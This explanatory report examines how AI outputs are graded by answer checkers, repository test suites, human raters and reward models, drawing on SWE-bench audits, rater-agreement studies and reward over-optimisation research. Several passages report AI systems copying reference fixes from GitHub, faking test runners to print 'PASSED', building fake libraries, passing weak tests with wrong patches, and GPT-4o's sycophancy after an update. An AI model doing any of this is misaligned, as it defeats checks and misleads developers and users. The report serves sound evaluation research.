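Xin found that one of four checkers rejected every off-by-one answer to keys below 10,000 and accepted every one from there upwards. This checker allows a relative error of up to 0.0001, so it rejects 501 for a key of 500 but accepts 10,001 for a key of 10,000. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers. The tolerance makes sense for a measured length, where rounding is harmless, but not for a count of arrangements.

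Checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Guessing works best when there are few possible answers. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but almost never when the answer is a six-digit number.

Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of problems that require translating a question into a database query. When the key is wrong, even a perfect comparison would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. Developers can find likely mistakes by looking for problems where strong models agree with one another but not with the key, although the models could share an error.

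### From single functions to whole repositories

Like the three tests of the sorting function in the first section, a program's test suite can try only a few inputs. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus expanded the tests in HumanEval, a 2021 collection of short Python problems, 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, models' scores fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed. EvalPlus also found mistakes in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

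Adding tests can cause acceptable programs to be rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that for MBPP, a similar collection, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. The extended tests had rejected the others for acceptable behaviour.

Professional programmers rarely write isolated functions. SWE-bench, released in 2023, instead uses real problems from open-source projects, where users report a bug or request a feature in a written "issue" and a programmer submits a change that resolves it. According to *UTBoost* (2025), the full benchmark contains 2,294 such pairs from 12 Python projects. Grading works as follows:

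1. The grader sets up a container, an isolated environment with the project's code as it was before the fix and all the software it needs.
2. The model reads the issue, explores the code and edits it. It does not see the tests that will grade the result.
3. The grader saves the model's edits as a patch, a list of added and removed lines.
4. It adds the tests that came with the original human fix and runs them.
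5. The patch passes only if two groups of tests succeed. One group failed before the fix and checks that the issue is gone. The other passed before the fix and checks that nothing else has broken.

The second group of tests does not cover the whole project. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix modified, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something covered by a different file.

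Human programmers had already written the tests, so turning a project's history into thousands of graded tasks took little new work. But they wrote each test to confirm one particular fix, not to accept every correct fix and reject everything else.

### Keeping the solution out of reach

Hiding the tests prevents a model from returning the values they expect without solving the task. The container also has to prevent it from finding the solution elsewhere. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects whose code is available on GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. A project's version history can also contain the later fix, so Dan and colleagues removed it from the containers.

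Test results can also be unreliable when the tests run in the container where the model worked, because the model may have changed the tools that run them. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a script that earned full marks without editing the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". They also saw several models build fake versions of software they could not download. The new procedure copies only the patch into a fresh container and runs the tests there. This leaves behind any changes outside the patch, but a fake library inside the patch still requires a separate check.

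Such measures add to the time and cost of a verdict. Checking a mathematical answer takes a few seconds at most on an ordinary processor, and Xin's audit cut off every check after five seconds. A repository's tests need a container, and the code may have to be compiled first. If each verdict took one minute, the 5.3 million verdicts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have taken about ten years in a single container. Developers can shorten the wait by running many containers at once, but this doesn't reduce the total computing required.

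Selecting tests carefully saves a lot of this time. The original grader for SWE-Bench Pro ran all of a project's tests for tasks in the Go programming language, which caused some runs to exceed their time or memory limits. Dan and colleagues limited testing on 253 tasks to the parts of the project that count towards the grade. They also found that some test runs started up to 128 parallel processes for a small file and then crashed, so a correct patch could fail because of the grader's settings.

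Agents also run tests themselves while they work. The model GLM-5.3 spent 30 to 58% of its working time on testing, building and automatic style checks, depending on the software that connected it to the project. Across three models, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This doesn't prove that testing caused the success, since an agent close to a solution may be more likely to have time left for tests.

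### Tests that miss requirements

Test suites that don't check every requirement let wrong programs pass. Tests can also require something that isn't in the task description, which can make correct programs fail.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for unmet requirements in 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five programming benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent listed what the task required, looked for gaps and wrote new tests. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second agent then confirmed that the task description required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the attempts were wrong.

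One task was to let programmers assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. The official tests always copied from one list to another. One model's program passed them but failed when a list was copied backwards onto itself. It overwrote values before copying them, so [1, 2, 3] became [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. Another task required a compressed file to be smaller than an earlier version, and the tests compared only the lengths. A model cut the end off the file, which made it smaller but unreadable.

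The share of wrong programs among those accepted varied widely between benchmarks, but the underlying false positive rate seems to have varied much less. It can be worked out from the counts that Yao and colleagues give, on the assumption that every attempt the tests rejected was wrong:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Wrong among accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
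| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the tests accepted 61 of 256 wrong attempts, counting all 195 rejected attempts as wrong. The accepted programs were more reliable on this benchmark mainly because the models solved more of its tasks. If some of the rejected attempts were right, there were fewer wrong attempts in total, so the actual false positive rates are higher.

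These figures rely on the judgement of AI systems, and a stricter procedure gives a far lower result for DeepSWE. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran 1,344 passing patches from that benchmark's public results alongside the reference solution. On something the task had specified, 542 behaved differently from the reference, but after three separate model reviews only 12 (0.9%) counted as definitely wrong. Rajan calls this a lower bound, and the two studies used different models and attempts. The gap between 0.9% and the other study's 43.5% still shows how much the result depends on which differences a reviewer counts as errors.

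Tests are even weaker when someone deliberately tries to beat them. In Rajan's study, an AI attacker found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a stronger attacker did so for 57.8%. Training a model on such tests can teach it to look for gaps in them.

### Tests that demand too much

Several audits have found that the official tests often go beyond the task description, although Yao and colleagues assume they never do. OpenAI had tried to prevent this in 2024 by creating SWE-bench Verified. Three software developers from a group of 93 reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

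By early 2026, the best models solved about 80% of those 500, and progress had slowed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers independently examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. An additional team rechecked any flaw that an engineer reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

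- In 49 problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One issue asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name failed immediately.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked functions that the description never mentioned. One human fix had resolved three separate issues about a mathematical function. The benchmark described one of them and tested all three.
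- The other 7 had various other flaws.

Tests that require details the problem description does not clearly state favour a model that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software, so its pass is evidence of memory as much as of programming skill.

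OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its container, and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Based on these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

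The four main problems were strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that missed part of the requested feature. The engineers chose missing test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. The engineers and agents agreed more about whether a task was broken than about why.

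Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, about two thirds. That total includes 223 tasks whose only individual change was to technical grading files and 15 whose edits fixed no defect, so it is not a count of unfair tasks. When instructions were unclear, engineers usually added the missing requirement and left the tests alone. In one task, a program had to list installed Mac applications, and the tests expected the name "Sample" where the instructions implied "Sample.app". No model had solved it. After the engineers added a sentence about removing ".app", all five systems they tried solved it.

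A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to solve each repaired task from its new instructions. The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Some of the improvement over earlier scores comes from better models, but such a high score would be almost impossible if many of the remaining tests still rejected correct solutions.

### How common are strict tests?

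OpenAI's figure of 59.4% applies to problems that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. Even if the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates the share of flawed problems across all 500. Aggarwal and Hu asked two AI models whether a competent programmer could write a correct fix from the description and still fail the tests. Among tasks that people had already assessed, the two models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of all problems in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

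The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions solved.

To check whether the flagged tasks had a low success rate because they were hard, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the suspicious test requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% of them passed. One task, for example, was to stop a date field from crashing when someone entered an enormous year, but the original tests required the program to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentioned.

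Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of those patches that were correct. But the difference between the two figures is large enough to show that many of the original failures came from the tests.

### What maintainers would accept

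Real projects require more of a code change than passing tests. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also care whether the code is readable, fits the project's style and will be easy to change later. In a March 2026 study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

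The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew that the changes had passed a set of tests. To measure how strict the maintainers were, the study also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68%.

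The study therefore treated 68% as the best achievable result. If the maintainers accepted a model's solutions to 34% of the issues, the model's adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with about 35 points lower without the adjustment. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have entered the project, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness.

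Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the issue or broke other code, so they were clear false positives. Others worked but were badly written, which was not a test error because the tests didn't measure code quality. Developers can add tests to catch missed bugs, but more tests can do little about awkward design.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each had only one try, while human programmers normally get comments and revise their work. Newer models may also write better code than the five in the study.

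### Why the two estimates of wrong rejections differ

The maintainers also looked at the 31 changes, across 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a failing change for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). This suggests that the tests almost never reject good work, but OpenAI found tests that do so in most of the problems it audited.

The main explanation is that OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. The maintainers' study covered a much more ordinary mix of problems and used several older models. A weaker model fails many fair tests because its program is wrong. As models improve, those failures disappear, and unfair tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Similarly, answer checkers reject more right answers from stronger models.

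The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI assessed whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged particular patches. A patch that an unfair test rejects may also be wrong for other reasons. A maintainer might also reject a working patch because of its style, and that patch would not be counted as wrongly rejected. The sample of 27 issues is also small, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%.

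Both results can therefore be correct. An average model that fails a test has probably written a wrong program, but when the best available models all fail the same test, a developer should read the test before concluding that the task is too hard.

### What it costs to check the tests

Audits are now a regular part of the cost of a test suite. Dan and colleagues paid 23 engineers for 404 hours to judge 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. One attempt at one of their tasks cost $2 to $3 in fees for the leading models they priced.

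AI audits are cheaper per task than engineers but still expensive compared with running the tests. Yao and colleagues cut the cost by 84.6%, to $4,037 on three benchmarks, by reusing new tests across all attempts at the same task. These figures imply that the full audit of the 2,931 passing attempts cost about $26,000, or $9 per attempt. The cheaper version found 72% of the errors that the full audit had found, but the full audit had rejected only about half of the attempts that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues mostly blame unclear task descriptions for the disagreement.

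Two hours of an engineer's time is easier to justify for a task that a model will try thousands of times than for one it will try once.

| | Answer key | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a verdict | A moment of ordinary processor time | Computing time to set up a container, build the code and run the tests |
| Cost of building the checker | Somebody must solve each problem once | Low if the project already has tests, plus about two engineer-hours for each suspicious task |
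| Latency | Usually well under five seconds | Seconds for a small function, often minutes for a large project |
| Task coverage | Questions with a short answer that somebody already knows | Programs whose correct behaviour somebody can show with examples |
| Requirement coverage | The final answer and none of the reasoning | Behaviour on the tested inputs, but not readability or design |
| False positives | Very few in mathematics, mostly from lucky guesses, loose tolerances and wrong keys | About a quarter of wrong attempts by Yao and colleagues' count, though stricter reviewers find far fewer |
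| False negatives | 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science | Uncommon for average models, but frequent on the tasks that the best models still fail |

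## Human raters

People can judge work that has no answer key or test suite, such as letters, medical advice and business plans. But their judgments are slow, expensive and inconsistent. In one case, software maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted.

### How people give verdicts

The simplest method is to ask raters which of two replies is better. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic hired crowd workers, who do small online jobs through sites such as Mechanical Turk. They chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

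Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which produced more comparisons for each answer read. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These pairs are not independent, because a rater who dislikes one answer will mark it down in every pair that includes it.

Raters can also give scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on Reddit posts, raters scored the accuracy of summaries from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (no false or misleading statements). A summary with even one small detail that wasn't in the post could score at most 5. Scores let researchers compare answers to different tasks, if raters use the scale in the same way.

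A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of written criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a writer called Katya (not her real name) who joins a project run by the data company Mercor. She and several hundred others invent questions for a chatbot, write an ideal answer to each, and list in detail what makes it ideal. Each task takes hours, but graders can apply the finished list to any number of answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, uses such criteria, and physicians have marked whether many answers meet them.

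Expert review is the most thorough method. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. For 220 of these tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared finished work by models and by a human expert without knowing which was which, and had to justify their choices in detail.

### Turning comparisons into scores

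Training usually needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives every answer a score s and links the scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 75 choose A. The formula gives 0.75 when the difference between the scores is ln(75/25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 give the same result as 6.10 and 5. Multiplying the difference by 174 converts it to Elo points, the chess rating scale, and puts A about 191 points ahead.

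The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 75 of 100 people prefer B to a third answer, C, then A is 2.20 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C. Reward models, which the next section covers, are trained on raters' choices using the same formula.

However, the formula gives each answer a single score for everyone. It treats the 25 votes for B as chance variation, although the people who cast them may all want something different from the other 75, such as a shorter answer.

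### How often raters agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a model.

| Judgment | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two summaries (2020) | Hired raters with one another | 72% |
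| Better answer to an instruction (2022) | Ouyang and colleagues' contractors with one another | 73%, and 77% in a second group |
| More helpful chatbot reply (2022) | Crowd workers with Anthropic's researchers | About 63% |
| Better piece of professional work (2025) | Professionals with one another | 71%, with partial credit when only one of them called a tie |
| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion (2026) | Physicians with one another | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
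| Better research proposal (2026) | Researchers with one another | 53% at first, 77% on selected pairs |

Coin tosses would agree half the time on a choice between two answers, so the researchers' first judgments were barely better than chance. The physicians' 77.5% is also less impressive than it looks. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

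κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The physicians' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.775 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Physicians reached 0.51 in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the same test.

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety test for AI that acts in the physical world, two experts checked whether each response identified the source of a risk and chose a suitable next action. Their kappa was between 0.97 and 1.00. Splitting a broad question into parts also helps. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 62% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

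The 77% agreement in the last row of the table applies only to clear cases, and agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals is much lower. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Over all judgments, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them. It reached 68% only for revised judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. For the final set, which produced the 77%, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

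### What disagreement means

Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 72% of the time, each rater is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and match a fourth rater 78% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using a majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the calculated 78%.

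But the same arithmetic applies if nobody makes a mistake and 17% of people prefer the other summary, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell errors from differences in taste. When raters disagree because of taste, a majority vote finds the more popular answer, and a model trained on that vote will favor the majority every time. People who are always in the minority will never get the answer they prefer.

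Asking raters why they disagree gives better evidence. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used an AI model to classify the causes of disagreement. In 26% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work. In 11%, the text was confusing or its link to the prompt was unclear. More care or better materials could fix both kinds of disagreement. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More facts wouldn't necessarily resolve those cases, and neither side need be wrong.

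Similarly, in HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but they fill in missing details differently. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer cases would reduce disagreement only slightly.

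Removing unusual raters hardly helps. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the seven physicians whose strictness was most unusual, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not help OpenAI's summarisation project either. Most disagreement seems to depend on the particular answer, which makes it hard to predict or remove through training.

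Discussion can produce much more agreement. The OpenAI researchers agreed on 73% of summaries when they worked separately, and on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of the increase may come from persuasion or politeness, since Baig and colleagues found little benefit when they checked against people outside the conversation.

### Pay and time

General rating work for the data company Surge pays around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry. Specialists can earn far more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares job adverts from different platforms. On 4 December 2026, median advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys as much as $400.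 These offers don't show how many hours of work people get, and one worker, Katya, had her first project end within days of joining it.

Expert verdicts also take a long time. A professional's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361, so checking the work took about a quarter as long as producing it. Patwardhan and colleagues based these costs on median wages for each occupation, and they expect experts as experienced as theirs to cost more.

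If human reviewers had given the 5.3 million verdicts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training at $86 each, the work would have cost roughly $460 million and taken 9.6 million hours.

The safety researchers in *TASTE* worked much faster. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that ten minutes is too little for a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, because one in six disagreements began with a misreading.

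AI companies spend heavily on this work. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $130 per person per day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. The money pays for writing questions, answers and rubrics as well as for ratings. *Feeding the machine* gives reported annual revenues of more than $1 billion for Surge and $870 million for its competitor Scale.

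A common estimate is that each leading AI laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on human data. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, attributes this figure to a TIME magazine investigation. A recruiter's guide, *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, gives the source as "TIME via micro1". Since micro1 sells such data, the estimate needs better support.

### Errors that raters share

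Having several people judge the same answer partly cancels out their independent mistakes, but not the mistakes they share, which training can build into the model's behavior.

Length can mislead raters because they can see at once that a long answer covers many points, but finding out whether the points are correct and necessary takes work. Signs of confidence can also mislead them. Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. Opening the links would have exposed the problem, but Anthropic hadn't expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

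*Feeding the machine* points out that a model can learn to flatter users much more easily than it can learn to check facts against reliable sources.

Some tasks require knowledge that raters lack. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers judged how well 900 AI responses supported people's control over their own decisions. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the workers disagreed with a model judge, the researchers usually sided with the model. They suggest the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each response.

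Specialists face a similar problem as models improve. In GDPval, professionals agreed most often about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. When other experts re-rated tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a human, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. Raters are therefore least consistent about the best work, where developers of strong models most need their help.

Tiredness and pay can also affect judgment. After Katya lost her first project, she accepted another at 6.30 on a Sunday evening and rated conversations until she had to sleep. Her story doesn't measure the effect of fatigue, but insecure work gives people a reason to continue when they are tired. Payment per task also rewards speed, and the summarisation project avoided this by paying raters by the hour. It repeated one type of comparison in most batches to check whether raters' standards drifted, and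 found little drift.

### When ChatGPT learned to please

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

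For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.7, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but if the developer adds the two signals together, the flattering answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it, but this trial partly relied on the same thumbs-up data, so it was unlikely to show that approval had become a poor guide. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

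The case is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence of how much harm the thumbs-up reward did, because OpenAI had combined several changes and its account gives no separate figures for that reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply seconds after reading it, but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad.

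*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still finds the buttons useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views are compatible with using thumbs-down ratings to find faults while keeping thumbs-up ratings out of the reward.

### Why developers still need people

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For example, most people can tell whether a letter of condolence sounds cold, but few could write a program to detect it. GDPval's experts judged slide decks, designs and customer conversations on structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

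People also evaluate other checkers. In earlier examples, two people confirmed GPT-4o's decisions about mathematical answers, and engineers found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified. Without such reviews, a developer could see that two automatic checkers disagreed but not which was wrong.

If each rater picks the better answer 83% of the time, even a perfect checker would match a single rater in only 83% of cases. Several independent opinions give a better standard than one for a small test set, but they cost too much for most training data. The summarisation project usually collected one opinion per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

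| | Crowd workers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a verdict | A little labour, at around $30 an hour for general work | $86 for a GDPval review at median wages, and more at the highest advertised rates |
| Cost of building the checker | Instructions, training and quality checks | Recruitment, realistic tasks and rubrics that take hours each to write |
| Latency | Short for one comparison; Anthropic updated its models with new data about once a week | About ten minutes for a research proposal, nearly two hours for professional work |
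| Task coverage | Everyday writing and conversation | Most work in the specialist's own field |
| Requirement coverage | Tone, clarity and apparent usefulness, but few factual checks | Most professional standards, but not consequences that appear later |
| False positives | Flattery, confident mistakes and invented links | Faults that take longer to find than the review allows |
| False negatives | Correct answers that are short or unwelcome | Sound work that doesn't fit the reviewer's expectations or priorities |

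## Model judges and reward models

Experts would have needed millions of hours to review every attempt in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. A language model can grade that many attempts, including work with no answer key or test suite, such as an essay or medical advice. Its verdict is a prediction of what a careful person would decide. Good judges are right more than 90% of the time when they have a correct answer to compare against, but they make many more mistakes when they don't. Training can then steer a model towards answers that exploit those mistakes.

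### Four designs

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and an answer | One number |
| Judge with a reference answer | A question, its known answer and an attempt | Yes or no |
| Judge with a rubric | A prompt, an answer and a list of weighted criteria | Yes or no for each criterion, which a program turns into a score |
| Process reward model | A problem and a solution divided into steps | A score for each step |

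A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a numerical score. It learns from pairs of answers that raters have compared. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability that the rater would choose the answer they preferred, and training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores the preferred answer 1.10 higher than the other, the probability is 75% and the loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. If it scores the preferred answer 1.10 lower, the probability is 25% and the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39, so the correction is larger. Once trained, the model can score an answer without comparing it to another.

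A judge with a reference answer can check answers without a rule for every notation. It can accept 12/36 when the reference is 1/3, or 45° when the reference is π/4. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told their judges to compare only the final results, ignoring differences in form, and not to solve the problem themselves. The judge writes out its comparison and ends with a yes or no.

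Rubric judges work through a list. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose somebody asks how to treat a mild burn. The rubric gives 5 points for saying to cool it under running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending butter. An answer that mentions only the water scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

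A process reward model can show where a solution goes wrong. If a model writes "12 of the 36 marbles are red", then "12/36 = 1/4", then "so the probability is 1/4", the process reward model should give the first line a high score and the other two low scores. GRPO with a final-answer check would penalise all three lines equally. But training a process reward model is expensive because people have to label individual steps, and those labels can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection, are incorrect. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased, which means much of the gain had come from wording rather than better reasoning.

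### The price and time of a judgment

OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). The cost of a judgment therefore depends on how much the judge reads and writes, and each token it writes costs five times as much as each token it reads.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide realistic lengths for a different benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*. Its science and mathematics questions average 186 tokens, and the model's solutions average 4,553. Reading both costs 4.7 cents, and an eight-token verdict adds almost nothing. If the judge writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning first, the total is about 25 cents. Reading only the question and the extracted final answer costs less than half a cent. The instructions and reference answer add a little to each figure.

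At these prices, judging the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would cost about $250,000 with short verdicts or $1.3 million with long ones, compared with $460 million for expert reviews.

A judge writes more when it grades with a rubric, because it usually explains its verdict on every criterion. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per prompt. If the question, answer and rubric take up 2,000 tokens and each verdict takes 40, one judgment costs about 7 cents, and a panel of three judges costs 22 cents.

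Judging time also depends mainly on output length. At 100 tokens per second, an eight-token verdict takes a fraction of a second to write, 26 short explanations take about ten seconds, and 4,000 tokens of reasoning take 40 seconds. Developers can run many judges at once, but Yan and colleagues point out that a judge writing out its reasoning can need about as much computing as the attempt it grades. This is why developers often choose small judges.

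### How a reward model fails under pressure

A reward model may rank ordinary answers well and still be a poor target for training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them.

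"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimised a language model against a small reward model, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation increased, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the true score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

The curve depends on how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would normally write. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the formula for best-of-n is:

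true gain = d(α − βd)

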